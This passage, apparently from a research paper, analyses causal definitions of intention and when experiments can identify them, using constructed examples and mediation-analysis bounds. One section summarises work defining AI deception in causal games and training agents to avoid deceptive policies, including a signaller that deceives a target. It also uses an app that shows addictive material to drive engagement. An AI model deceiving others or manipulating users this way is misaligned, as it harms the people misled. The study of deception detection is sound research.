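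| With O′ fixed, some reference action is at least as good as *a* | Nested counterfactual | Holds for O alone | Fails for O alone |
| With any smaller non-empty set fixed, *a* is still strictly better | Nested counterfactual | Nothing to check for O alone | Rules out O and R together |
| **Intending to bring about O=*o*** | | | |
| The agent intends to affect O | Nested counterfactual | Holds | Fails |
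| *o* is possible under *a* | Interventional facts | Holds for both headings | Holds for both headings |
| No other possible value is better | Interventional facts | Both headings tie | Both headings tie |

### Why the original examples do not show the problem

Most of the 2018 examples are deterministic once the model is known. Louis's bomb is certain to kill both people at the table, and Daniel's programme is certain to support five schools. The outcome's value under the chosen action is then a single known number, so "five schools, as under programme 1" just means five schools. An experimenter could therefore determine the nested counterfactual with an ordinary intervention, by setting the number of schools to five, running programme 2 and recording the result.

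Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss some actions with uncertain results, such as a risky operation for lung cancer and the purchase of a lottery ticket. These cases don't show the problem either, but for a different reason. Suppose that a cure is worth 1, that an operation has a 30% chance of achieving it, and that the patient is certain to die without the operation. The operation has an expected utility of 0.3. If the doctor does not operate, but in each setting the patient has the result the operation would have produced, the expected utility is again 0.3, so the doctor intended to affect the patient's survival. The calculation uses only the 30% figure, because a cure is worth the same in every setting. A submarine's heading, by contrast, is worth something to the spy only if it matches the location of the mines, and in both models that location also determines the heading under D=1.

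Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves have doubts about using the word "intends" in such cases. They find it more natural to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket *hopes* to win the largest prize, and they suggest that hoping might extend to any reasonably good result, not just the best.

### Uncertainty about the model

The problem remains even in a deterministic world if the agent is unsure how that world works. An epistemic state covers both chance and uncertainty about the equations, so both enter the inequality in the same way.

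Replacing the coin flip in the submarine example with fixed mine positions gives four deterministic models. Models 1a and 1b are Model 1 with the mines always on side 0 and always on side 1, respectively, and Models 2a and 2b are Model 2 with the mines fixed in the same way.

| | Heading | The submarine hits a mine when | D=0, O as under D=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1a | O=1−D | O=0 | R=1 |
| Model 1b | O=D | O=1 | R=1 |
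| Model 2a | O=0 | O≠D | R=0 |
| Model 2b | O=1 | O=D | R=0 |

One spy gives probability 1/2 to each of Models 1a and 1b, and another gives probability 1/2 to each of Models 2a and 2b. Neither spy believes that chance is involved, but the sums in the inequality are the same as before. Both expect D=1 to yield 1 and D=0 to yield 0, but for D=0 with the heading fixed, one expects 1 and the other expects 0. They also agree on the probability of every result of any single experiment. Not knowing which model is true has the same effect as not seeing the coin, because the unknown fact influences both where the submarine goes and whether going there leads to a mine.

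For an investigator, the two situations differ only in that a fixed law allows repeated trials of the same setting, whereas a coin flipped afresh on every voyage does not. If the submarine goes to side 0 under D=1 and to side 1 under D=0, Model 1a is true, and if it goes to side 0 both times, Model 2a is true. But these trials establish how the world works, and the verdict depends on what the spy believed before it acted. The investigator could learn more by asking each spy to predict a pair of voyages, because one spy would expect the heading to change with the action and the other would expect it to stay the same. If the submarine sails only once, neither prediction affects what the spy does.

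### The choice of variables

The verdict can also change for a reason unrelated to hidden factors. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. If lives have equal value, pulling the lever is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the man were certain to die whether or not the agent pulled the lever, leaving it alone would still not be better, so his death is a side effect.

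In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. People usually judge pulling the lever to be less acceptable here. Suppose the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, his death and the trolley stopping, and that the hit causes the other two. If the trolley were going to hit him anyway, the five would be safe and the agent would have no reason to pull the lever, so the agent intended to hit him. If he were going to die without being hit, the trolley would continue towards the five and the agent would still pull the lever, so by this model the agent did not intend to kill him.

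Now suppose the model has no variable for the hit, and the man's death stops the trolley. Making his death certain then saves the five, so the agent intended to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this simpler model is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. They accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, as causation and blameworthiness do.

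This dependence differs from the one in the submarine example. Both trolley models are deterministic, so every comparison in them corresponds to a possible experiment. In principle, someone could protect the man well enough that he survives the impact and see whether the trolley still stops. That would show whether the hit or the death stops the trolley. The only remaining question would be whether the agent distinguished between the two. In the submarine example, the verdict changes between Models 1 and 2 even though they have the same variables.

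Beckers suggested a second example, in which a student studies for an exam. Studying costs her 1 and leads to good grades, which lead to a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each, so studying is worth 19. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so the grades alone form a minimal set. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10 and she would still study. The definition therefore implies that she did not intend to get a job, although the job would have been reason enough to study.

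Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If the 10 units come from that feeling and not from the grades, neither the feeling nor the job is enough alone, but together they are worth 20, so they form a minimal set and she intends to get the job. In ordinary life the feeling always accompanies the grades, so her choices would be the same with or without the extra variable.

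## Intentionally causing an outcome in a particular case

Ward and colleagues wanted a definition under which an agent could cause an outcome intentionally on one occasion and unintentionally on another. Unlike the 2018 definition, theirs therefore refers to the setting in which the agent acted. They guarantee an outcome in some settings and do not intervene on it in the rest. This makes the verdicts more precise but harder to check. Experiments can sometimes show that an agent intended to affect a variable without showing whether it intentionally caused the result that occurred.

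### The lost signal and the sleeping user

In Ward and colleagues' example, a spy can see where the mines are and signals a heading to the enemy's submarines. The spy intentionally causes them to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when the mines are in the west. Suppose the signal sometimes fails to arrive, and a submarine then picks a direction at random. If the submarine happens to pick the minefield, the spy gets the result it wanted but did not intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have gone there whatever the spy did.

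The video app whose user falls asleep has the same structure. Ward and colleagues use it to criticize Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about a particular value. They argue that the definition can imply that an agent intends an outcome it cannot influence, and can also imply that an agent does not intend the outcome that was its reason for acting.

A constructed example shows how this happens. Suppose that the app gets a value of 2 if the user falls asleep with it running, 1 if the user watches, and 0 if the user does neither. The user falls asleep with probability 0.2 whatever the app shows, and is otherwise equally likely to want comedy or drama. Always showing addictive material is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and always showing comedy is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. If comedy led to the same behaviour as addictive material, it would also be worth 1.2, so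 the app intends to affect the user's behaviour. But the 2018 definition counts only the best possible value as intended, which here is sleep. It therefore implies that the app intends the user to fall asleep, which the app cannot influence, and does not intend the user to watch.

The complaint about missing intentions depends on sleep being worth more than watching. If the two were worth the same and the model did not distinguish them, the definition would imply that the app intends a viewing, which is wrong only on nights when the user is asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's suggestion that an agent may hope for any reasonably good result would also help with this complaint but not with the other, since sleep would still be among the good results.

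### Guaranteeing an outcome in some settings only

Ward and colleagues' solution is the *contextual intervention*, which replaces a variable's equation only in chosen settings. For example, it could make the user watch whenever they are in the mood for drama, but let them respond normally when they are in the mood for comedy.

With this tool, an agent that follows a policy π *intentionally causes* the outcomes of a set of variables O in a setting *e* if three conditions hold:

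1. There is a set of variables Y that contains O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings. For every variable in O, that set includes *e*.
2. Some policy in the reference set would be worth at least as much as π if each variable in Y kept, in its own settings, the value that π would have given it.
3. No proper subset of Y, or of any of the sets of settings, satisfies condition 2.

In the version of the app where the user is always awake, the policy of always showing addictive material is worth 1. If the reference set contains only the policy of always showing comedy, the addictive policy is compared with one worth 1/2. A user who wants comedy watches under either policy, so guaranteeing a viewing in that setting changes nothing. Guaranteeing one when the user wants drama raises the comedy policy's value to 1. The drama setting is therefore the minimal set, and an app that follows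 the addictive policy intentionally causes the viewing when the user wants drama but not when the user wants comedy. If the reference set also contains the policy of always showing drama, the same reasoning implies that the app intentionally causes the viewing in both moods. If the reference set contains only the policy that matches the user's mood, the addictive policy has no advantage, and the app intentionally causes nothing.

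Ward and colleagues' definition also removes the odd result for Model 1 of the submarine pair, where the 2018 definition implied that the spy intends both headings wherever the mines are. Under their definition, the spy intentionally causes a heading to side 0 when the mines are on side 0, and a heading to side 1 when they are on side 1. In Model 2, where the heading does not depend on the spy, the spy intentionally causes neither. The definition still gives different results for two models that no experiment on the measured variables can tell apart.

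Failed attempts are harder to describe in these terms. Ward and colleagues discuss a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who would certainly die otherwise. If the patient dies anyway, the surgeon did not intentionally cause the death, because it would also have happened without the operation. But because the patient doesn't survive in that setting, the definition can't imply that the surgeon was trying to save the patient there. It can only imply that the surgeon intentionally causes survival in the settings where the operation works. Ashton requires that intention not depend on success, and Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets this requirement because intention depends on the agent's model, not on reality. That argument covers an agent who was mistaken about the world, but it less clearly covers a surgeon who knew that the operation might fail.

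A contextual intervention would also be difficult to carry out. Ward and colleagues point out that the altered variable may depend on every background factor in the model, even those that did not affect it before. An experimenter would therefore have to know the setting before deciding whether to intervene, and settings include factors that nobody measures.

### Deception, and whether other agents adapt

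Ward and colleagues used an earlier version of this definition in a 2023 paper on deception in structural causal games. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) summarises the resulting definition of deception: one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that the intention condition excludes accidental misleading.

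Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target that sees this decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

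A signaller that always defends gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. An honest signaller, which retreats when weak, would get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, or 3 if the target were certain not to attack a weak signaller. The signaller therefore intentionally causes the target not to attack when the signaller is weak. When the signaller is strong, the target would not attack an honest signaller either, so the signaller does not intentionally cause this outcome. This matches the verdict on deception, since the target has a false belief only when the signaller is weak.

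Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that goes through every setting of a game and checks the clauses in each. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and in both of their small games the agent learned the best honest policy. The program can check each setting because it has the game's equations, which an outside investigator would usually not have.

The calculation above assumes that the target keeps its policy when the signaller changes its own. Sahbane and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, because deception is rare enough in their games that trusting the signal remains the target's best policy. The assumption does not affect the result in the war game, since attacking only after a retreat is also the best reply to an honest signaller.

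Whether an agent intentionally causes an outcome can depend on how other agents would respond to a different policy. In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, a signaller sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a report to a target that bets on the number. In a simplified version, the signaller gets a reward of 1 if the bet is right and always reports the true number. The alternative policy is to always report the next number up, with 0 after 2. If the target would go on betting on whatever the signaller reports, every bet under the alternative policy is wrong, so the honest signaller intentionally causes the correct bet in every setting. If the target would learn about the new policy and decode the reports, every bet is right under both policies, so the signaller intentionally causes none of them.

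The same difference mattered in Hammond and colleagues' job-market game. They call an intervention *pre-policy* if it comes before the agents choose their policies and *post-policy* if it comes afterwards. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that agents keep their policies after a post-policy intervention, even if these are no longer rational. The 2024 definition covers a single decision-maker and represents the app's user by an equation, so the user's way of responding stays fixed. In the appendix, Ward and colleagues restate the 2018 definition for two agents and give only one of them an alternative policy, which suggests the same convention.

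An investigator could in principle test either version, by changing the signaller's policy without telling the target or by giving the target time to adjust. Letting the target adjust is difficult because a game can have several equilibria. Mishra and colleagues therefore evaluate questions about games over a set of policy profiles, not a single one. In the game with the coded reports, the target might decode them or come to ignore them, and the signaller's intention could depend on which would happen.

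### How often the outcome would have happened anyway

Even with one agent, experiments may answer a general question about intention but not the same question about a particular setting. In a constructed variation on the video app, the user watches with probability 0.6 if the app shows addictive material and 0.5 if it shows a comedy, and the app gets 1 for a viewing. The app shows addictive material. If viewing were guaranteed to turn out as it does with addictive material, showing a comedy would also be worth 0.6, so the app intended to affect viewing. This calculation needs only the two probabilities, which trials can measure.

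Whether the app intentionally caused a particular viewing depends on what the user would have done that evening if the app had shown a comedy. If the user would have watched the comedy, guaranteeing a viewing in that setting changes nothing, so the setting cannot belong to a minimal set. An agent that intends a single outcome therefore intentionally causes it only in settings where the outcome would not have occurred under the alternative.

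Suppose there are ten equally likely settings and the user watches the comedy in settings 1 to 5. If the user watches the addictive material in settings 1 to 6, only the viewing in setting 6 depends on the app's choice. If the user instead watches it in settings 5 to 10, the viewings in settings 6 to 10 depend on the app's choice. In both cases, guaranteeing a viewing in any one setting where it depends on the app's choice raises the value of the comedy from 0.5 to 0.6, so each such setting is a minimal set by itself. The app therefore intentionally causes one viewing in six in the first case and five in six in the second, although the trials have the same results in both.

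Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that these are the extremes. They study the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. When nothing influences both the choice of action and the outcome, it lies between

max(0, P(O | do(D=1)) − P(O | do(D=0))) / P(O | do(D=1))

and

min(P(O | do(D=1)), 1 − P(O | do(D=0))) / P(O | do(D=1)).

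For 0.6 and 0.5, the bounds are 0.1/0.6 and 0.5/0.6, or about 17% and 83%. Tian and Pearl show that no one can narrow them without further assumptions or data. If addictive material never put off a user who would have watched the comedy, the true figure would be the lower bound, 17%, but the trials cannot confirm that assumption.

The range is narrower in some cases. The robotic surgeon's patient never survives without the operation, so both bounds equal 1 and the surgeon intentionally causes every survival. Observing the agent's own choices can also narrow the range if the agent acts on information that the investigator lacks. Suppose the app shows addictive material on half of all evenings and comedy on the rest, and the user watches on 90% of the evenings with addictive material and 50% of those with comedy. The trials still give viewing rates of 0.6 with addictive material and 0.5 with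 comedy. If the app showed comedy every night, the user would therefore not watch on 50 out of 100 evenings. The app did show comedy on 25 of these, so the other 25 must be among the 50 evenings with addictive material. The user watched on 45 of those 50, so 20 to 25 of the 45 viewings (44% to 56%) would not have occurred with comedy. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to narrow such bounds further.

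Knowing that an outcome would not have occurred otherwise is not always enough to show that an agent intentionally caused it. Suppose a researcher can get a grant worth 1 only by applying, which takes effort worth 0.4. The application succeeds only if Reviewer A (probability 0.5) or Reviewer B (probability 0.2) handles it, so applying is worth 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the grant were guaranteed in the setting where A handles the application, not applying would be worth 0.5, which is more than applying is worth, while a guarantee in B's setting would make it worth only 0.2. The minimal set therefore contains only A's setting, and the researcher intentionally causes the award if A handles the application but not if B does.

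Adding an unrelated coin flip to the model changes this. The coin splits A's setting into two of probability 0.25 each and B's into two of probability 0.1 each. One of A's settings and one of B's together make not applying worth 0.35, and neither is enough alone. Each of B's settings now belongs to a minimal set, so the researcher intentionally causes the award whoever handles the application. The coin affects neither the application nor the award, so no experiment on them could show whether the model should include it.

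### Independent background factors do not remove the problem

Ward and colleagues assume that each variable has its own background factor and that these factors are independent. A second constructed pair of models shows that, even under this assumption, measuring every variable is not enough. The problem can therefore arise without a hidden common cause like the coin in the first pair of submarine models, which affected both the heading and the result.

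A spy can bribe a harbour master (D=1) at a cost of 0.3. A convoy will use harbour W, which is either 0 or 1. Raiders ask the harbour master where to go, then go to harbour O. If the spy pays the bribe, the harbour master tells the truth, so O=W. Otherwise he names the wrong harbour, so O=1−W. The spy gets 1 if the raiders find the convoy. The bribe can also change the convoy's plans, so W depends on both D and one background factor E, which has five equally likely values. The model has two versions, which differ in how the convoy behaves if the spy pays the bribe but not otherwise.

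| | E=1 | E=2 | E=3 | E=4 | E=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, both versions | W=1, O=0 | W=1, O=0 | W=0, O=1 | W=0, O=1 | W=0, O=1 |
| Bribe, version A | W=1, O=1 | W=1, O=1 | W=1, O=1 | W=0, O=0 | W=0, O=0 |
| Bribe, version B | W=0, O=0 | W=0, O=0 | W=1, O=1 | W=1, O=1 | W=1, O=1 |

In both versions, the convoy uses harbour 1 with probability 0.4 if the spy does not pay and 0.6 if the spy does. Everything else follows from D, W and O by the same rules, so every experiment on any of the variables has the same distribution of results in both versions. But the bribe changes which harbour the convoy uses in only one setting out of five in version A, and in every setting in version B.

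The spy pays the bribe. The table below applies the clause that Ward and colleagues adapted from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to affect a variable, which holds outcomes fixed in every setting.

| Expected utility | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No bribe | 0 | 0 |
| No bribe, W as under the bribe | 0 | 0 |
| No bribe, O as under the bribe | 0.8 | 0 |
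| No bribe, W and O as under the bribe | 1 | 1 |

In version A, fixing the raiders' destination is enough to make the bribe pointless, because the convoy would usually have been there anyway, so the spy intends to affect O but not W. In version B, fixing the destination alone is not enough, because without the bribe the convoy would be at the other harbour. Fixing the convoy's harbour alone is not enough either, because the harbour master would send the raiders to the wrong one. The minimal set contains both variables, so the spy intends to affect both O and W.

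This depends on the value of not bribing while the raiders go where they would have gone under the bribe. That value equals the probability that the convoy would use the same harbour with and without the bribe. Any probability from 0 to 0.8 is consistent with the experiments, and the two versions are the ends of that range. Independence does not narrow the range, because the same factor E determines the convoy's harbour under both actions, and each trial shows the harbour under only one of them.

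The definition with settings also separates the versions. In version B, the spy intentionally causes both the convoy's harbour and the raiders' destination in every setting. In version A, it intentionally causes the convoy's harbour in at most one of the five settings. It intentionally causes only the raiders' destination in settings 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the result in setting 3 depends on how one reads the minimality condition. If a smaller set of variables may come with any settings, fixing O alone is enough, and the spy never intentionally causes the convoy's harbour, W. If the smaller set must keep the same settings, the spy also intentionally causes the convoy's harbour in setting 3.

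### Causing an outcome that would have been the same

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective model. As a corollary, if an outcome in some setting would be the same under every policy, the agent does not intentionally cause it there. They present this as an advantage over the 2018 definition, under which the app could intend that the user fall asleep.

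Version B is a counterexample to the corollary. The raiders go to harbour 0 in settings 1 and 2 and to harbour 1 in the others, whether or not the spy pays. Yet their destination belongs to a minimal set. In any one setting, not bribing yields 1 if both variables keep the values they have under the bribe, and 0 otherwise. Fixing both variables in four settings raises the value of not bribing to 0.8, which is more than 0.7, while fixing them in three raises it only to 0.6. Any four settings are therefore minimal, and every setting belongs to some group of four. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the spy intentionally causes a destination that it cannot change. This calculation is not in their paper, but they do prove a result that supports it. An agent that intends to affect a variable intentionally causes at least one of its outcomes, and in version B the spy intends to affect O.

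One step in the proof of the theorem fails. Ward and colleagues reason that if O would have the same value under the alternative policy, fixing it in that setting is redundant, so the setting cannot belong to a minimal set. This is true when O is the only variable fixed. In version B, the convoy's harbour is also fixed, and the unbribed harbour master responds by naming the other harbour. Fixing O is then necessary to keep the raiders from going there.

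The theorem still holds because Ward and colleagues adopt Halpern's definition of actual causation. As in Frankfurt's case, this definition can hold other variables at their actual values while the decision changes. In version B, suppose the spy pays and the convoy uses harbour 1. If the spy had not paid but the convoy had still used harbour 1, the raiders would have gone to harbour 0, so the bribe is an actual cause of their going to harbour 1.

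The same argument works in general. If a setting belongs to the minimal set for O, removing it must make a difference. So O would have a different value in that setting under the alternative policy, with the other members of the minimal set still at their original values wherever the definition fixes them. Halpern's definition allows us to hold those other members fixed, so the decision is an actual cause of the outcome. Ward and colleagues hold no other variables fixed in their proof or in their argument for the corollary, which is why the corollary does not follow from the theorem.

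If we accept the verdict in version B because the spy wanted the raiders to end up where the convoy was, then an agent can intentionally cause an outcome that it knows it cannot change. Ward and colleagues objected to the 2018 definition for allowing this. The corollary holds when the minimal set contains only one variable. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* cites similar claims from the 2023 paper on deception, including that an agent cannot intentionally cause what it cannot influence. If the earlier definition also allows an agent to intend several outcomes together, that claim needs the same restriction.

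## When interventions alone settle the verdict

In both matched pairs, experiments do not determine how well the alternative action would have done if an outcome had stayed as the chosen action would have made it. Epidemiologists face the same question in *mediation analysis*, which asks how much of a treatment's benefit comes from its effect on some intermediate variable. Results from this field show when experiments can answer the question, and so when they can settle a verdict about intention.

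### Intention as a question about mediation

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the central quantity to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland. They wanted to know, for example, how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not pass through blood pressure. Pearl adopted their definition and renamed the quantity the *natural direct effect*. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines it as the change in the average outcome when the action changes but the intermediate variable keeps, in each setting, the value it would have had under the original action.

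To apply this to intention, take the chosen action D=1 as the original, D=0 as the new action, O as the intermediate variable and the agent's utility U as the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first condition then requires that the natural direct effect of switching to D=0 not be negative. It helps to split what the agent gained by choosing D=1 into two parts:

- the gain through O: E[U(D=0, O as under D=1)] − E[U(D=0)];
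- the gain from everything else the action does: E[U(D=1)] − E[U(D=0, O as under D=1)].

O accounts for the choice if the gain from everything else is zero or negative, which means O provides at least the full advantage of D=1.

Pearl uses a drug trial to explain why this split is hard to measure. The drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin affects the disease. To find the natural direct effect, a doctor would have to learn how much aspirin each patient takes without the drug, then give the same patient the drug with that amount of aspirin. Two randomised groups cannot replace testing each patient twice, because nobody knows how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the drug.

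### The mediation formula

The difficulty disappears if O has only one possible value under the chosen action, as in the example of Louis's bomb, because an investigator can then set O to that value and try the alternative action. The utility may still vary from trial to trial. A little randomness in O causes only a small error. If O takes its usual value with probability 0.99 under D=1, the nested counterfactual can differ from the measured quantity in at most 1% of settings, so the average is wrong by at most 1% of the difference between the best and worst utilities.

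When O varies more than that, the settings can be grouped by the value *o* that D=1 would produce. Within each group, the nested counterfactual is the utility of D=0 with O set to *o*. The quantity is therefore a weighted average of the groups' average utilities, where each group's weight is its probability, P(O=*o* | do(D=1)).

An experimenter who tries D=0 does not know which settings those are. But suppose that they are neither better nor worse than the rest for an agent that does D=0 and gets O=*o*. The average over them then equals the average over all settings, and the result is Pearl's *mediation formula*:

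E[U(D=0, O as under D=1)] = Σ P(O=*o* | do(D=1)) × E[U | do(D=0, O=*o*)], summed over the values *o*.

Two ordinary experiments give every term on the right-hand side. In one, we set D=1 and count how often each value of O occurs. In the other, we set D=0 together with each value of O and record the utility.

In a constructed example, a garage's booking system can phone a customer to remind them of an appointment (D=1) or not (D=0). The customer turns up (O=1) with probability 0.9 after a call and 0.2 without one. A visit is worth 10 and a call costs 3, so the utility is 10·O − 3·D. Calling is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and not calling is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. By the mediation formula, not calling would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if customers were as likely to turn up as they are after a call. Since 9 is more than 6, the system intended to affect whether the customer came. Calling gains 4 over not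 calling, which is 7 from the higher chance of a visit minus 3 for the call.

The formula holds if the background factors are independent and O and the utility have no common cause except the action. If they share another cause that the action doesn't affect, Pearl proves that an observer who can measure it may apply the formula separately for each of its values and average the results. The hidden coin N in the submarine example, which decides where the mines lie at the start, is such a cause. The formula correctly gives 1 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2 if the observer sees N, but otherwise it incorrectly gives 1/2 in both.

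That observer could at least notice the mistake. With D=1, every submarine hits a mine when the heading is left alone, but only half do when the experimenter sets it. Something hidden must therefore influence both the heading and the result. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes this comparison as a test for hidden common causes and shows that passing it is not enough.

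Their example is a pair of imaginary studies of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness that can itself damage the eyes. Some people are readier than others to accept treatment. Inside a trial, chance decides who gets the drug and a clinic offers treatment for the side effect, so readiness influences who uses the clinic but not who gets the drug. Outside the trial, people can buy the drug in shops but have no clinic, so readiness influences who takes the drug but has no further effect on sight. Neither group on its own has a common cause of taking the drug and losing sight.

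How would people's sight fare if they had the clinic but took the drug only if they would have bought it themselves? Their readiness to accept treatment affects both whether they take the drug and whether they use the clinic. In an invented example, half the people are ready to accept treatment, the drug harms everyone who doesn't use the clinic, and nobody else loses their sight. The people who would buy the drug are the same people who would use the clinic, so nobody is harmed. The mediation formula instead multiplies the half who would buy the drug by the half of trial patients it harms, and gives 25% harmed. No randomised experiment on group, drug and sight would expose the error.

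The assumption that fails is a *cross-world independence*, meaning that what someone would do in one group gives no information about how they would fare in the other. Ward and colleagues' models include this assumption whenever the modeller has listed every common cause, because each variable has its own independent background factor. If the modeller left out readiness, the model would be wrong in a way that experiments on the remaining variables could not reveal.

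### The recanting witness

Even with a complete list of variables and independent background factors, experiments may not determine the effect along a particular causal path. Pearl gave an example and left it to his readers to find out when this happens. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, in a model with independent background factors and no hidden variables, the effect along a chosen set of paths is identifiable if and only if there is no *recanting witness*.

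For a question about intention, a recanting witness is a variable that the action affects and that affects the utility both through O and around it. On the route through O, the variable must have the value it would have under D=1, while on the route around O it must have the value it would have under D=0. Unlike the coin N, this variable responds to the action, so measuring it doesn't help, because each trial shows only one of the two values.

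In the second matched pair, where a spy bribes a harbour master to tell raiders the truth, the convoy's harbour W is a recanting witness. The bribe can change W, which influences where the harbour master sends the raiders and determines whether they find the convoy there. Keeping the raiders' destination as it would be under the bribe, while the convoy sails as it would without one, requires W to take its values with and without the bribe at once.

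*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) moves from one action to the other by switching one causal path at a time. This gives five nested quantities in a fixed order, and only the middle one is not identifiable under the standard assumptions. That quantity, in which the witness takes its value under the new action but the outcome keeps its value under the old one, determines whether fixing the raiders' destination alone would make the bribe pointless. Experiments can identify the value of fixing the convoy's harbour alone (0) and of fixing both variables (1), so they establish that the harbour and the destination together account for the bribe, but not whether the destination alone would have been enough.

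### What bounds can still establish

Experiments restrict the open quantity to an interval. Robins and colleagues give bounds, from earlier work by Robins and Richardson, for an outcome O and a result that each have two values. For each value *o*, the bounds use the probability that D=1 produces *o* and the probability that D=0 with O set to *o* succeeds. The probability that both hold in the same setting is at most the smaller of the two, and at least their sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Summing these upper and lower limits over the values of O gives the bounds.

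For the spy, the raiders go to harbour 0 under the bribe with probability 0.4, and a trip to harbour 0 without the bribe finds the convoy with probability 0.6, so the probability that both are true is between 0 and 0.4. For harbour 1 the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the same range. Adding the two ranges gives the range from 0 to 0.8 mentioned earlier, which includes 0.7, the value of bribing, where the verdict changes.

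The interval extends to both sides of the value of bribing because of the particular numbers. Slightly different numbers can put it entirely on one side.

| Probability that the convoy uses harbour 1, without and with the bribe | Cost of the bribe | Value of bribing | Value of not bribing, with the raiders' destination kept | What the spy intends to affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 to 0.8 | Open |
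| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.8 | Destination and convoy's harbour |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 to 0.95 | Destination only |

If the bribe is cheap, the destination alone could never make up for losing it, but if the convoy hardly ever changes its plans, the destination alone always could. These verdicts hold in every model that agrees with the experiments, so as long as the spy expects the results the experiments show, an investigator does not need to find out which of those models the spy believes.

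Bellot and colleagues use the same rule to predict choices. They exclude a decision only if some alternative is better in every internal model that fits the agent's behaviour. In their example of a medical AI facing patients with artificially altered blood pressure, the advantage of one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so they can exclude neither.

An added assumption can shrink an interval to a point. One such assumption is *monotonicity*, which here means that the bribe never moves the convoy from harbour 1 to harbour 0. Without the bribe, the convoy uses harbour 1 in 40% of settings, and under this assumption it would still do so with the bribe. The bribe then changes the convoy's harbour only in the extra 20% of settings, which fixes the open quantity at 0.8. The spy therefore intends to affect only the destination. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect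 Identification* (2026), which is about choosing the experiments that narrow such bounds the most, lists monotonicity as an assumption, not a possible experiment.

In the submarine example, the monotonicity assumption decides the verdict by excluding Model 1. The submarine goes to each side half the time under either action. If D=1 never turns it from side 1 to side 0, it can never turn it from side 0 to side 1 either, because the frequencies would then differ. The heading must therefore be the same under both actions, as in Model 2, and the spy did not intend to affect it. But a spy who steers submarines towards the mines turns them one way or the other depending on where the mines lie, so monotonicity is false when the spy does intend the heading.

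It also helps to assume that the action, apart from its effect on O, adds the same amount to the utility in every setting. The nested counterfactual then differs from the value of the chosen action by that amount, even if a hidden cause links O to the utility. The garage's booking system satisfies this assumption, since the 9 exceeds the 6 by the cost of the call. Model 1 also satisfies it, with an amount of zero, because only the match between heading and mines matters there. Model 2 doesn't, because the action changes which heading leads to a hit. Yet in both models, experiments on the measured variables give the results we would expect if the amount were zero.

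Some knowledge of the mechanism is therefore necessary, and in physical systems it may be available. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) derives a similar additive rule from the assumption that actions and disturbances affect a system through separate channels. An observer can then work out the disturbance from what happened and reuse it to predict the result of another action, and the paper bounds the error of this prediction. The rule can fail where objects make contact or where a fault multiplies the effect of the action.

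### Producing the counterfactual physically

Robins and colleagues propose measuring such quantities directly by splitting the action. In their example, which is like Pearl's, nicotine-free cigarettes are about to come on the market. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins do not affect blood pressure. Someone who smokes the new cigarettes then has the blood pressure of a non-smoker and otherwise the risks of a smoker. A trial of the new cigarettes would produce this nested counterfactual in real people and show whether the mediation formula had given the right answer.

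The spy's action in the submarine example might be divisible in the same way. Suppose we extend the story so that the spy acts by sending a signal to both the submarine and a minelaying ship. In Model 1 only the submarine responds to it, and in Model 2 only the minelayer does. An experimenter who intercepts the signal could pass on "1" to the submarine and "0" to the minelayer. The submarine would then go where D=1 would have sent it, while everything else would happen as under D=0. It would always hit a mine in Model 1 and never in Model 2, so one voyage would be enough to distinguish the models.

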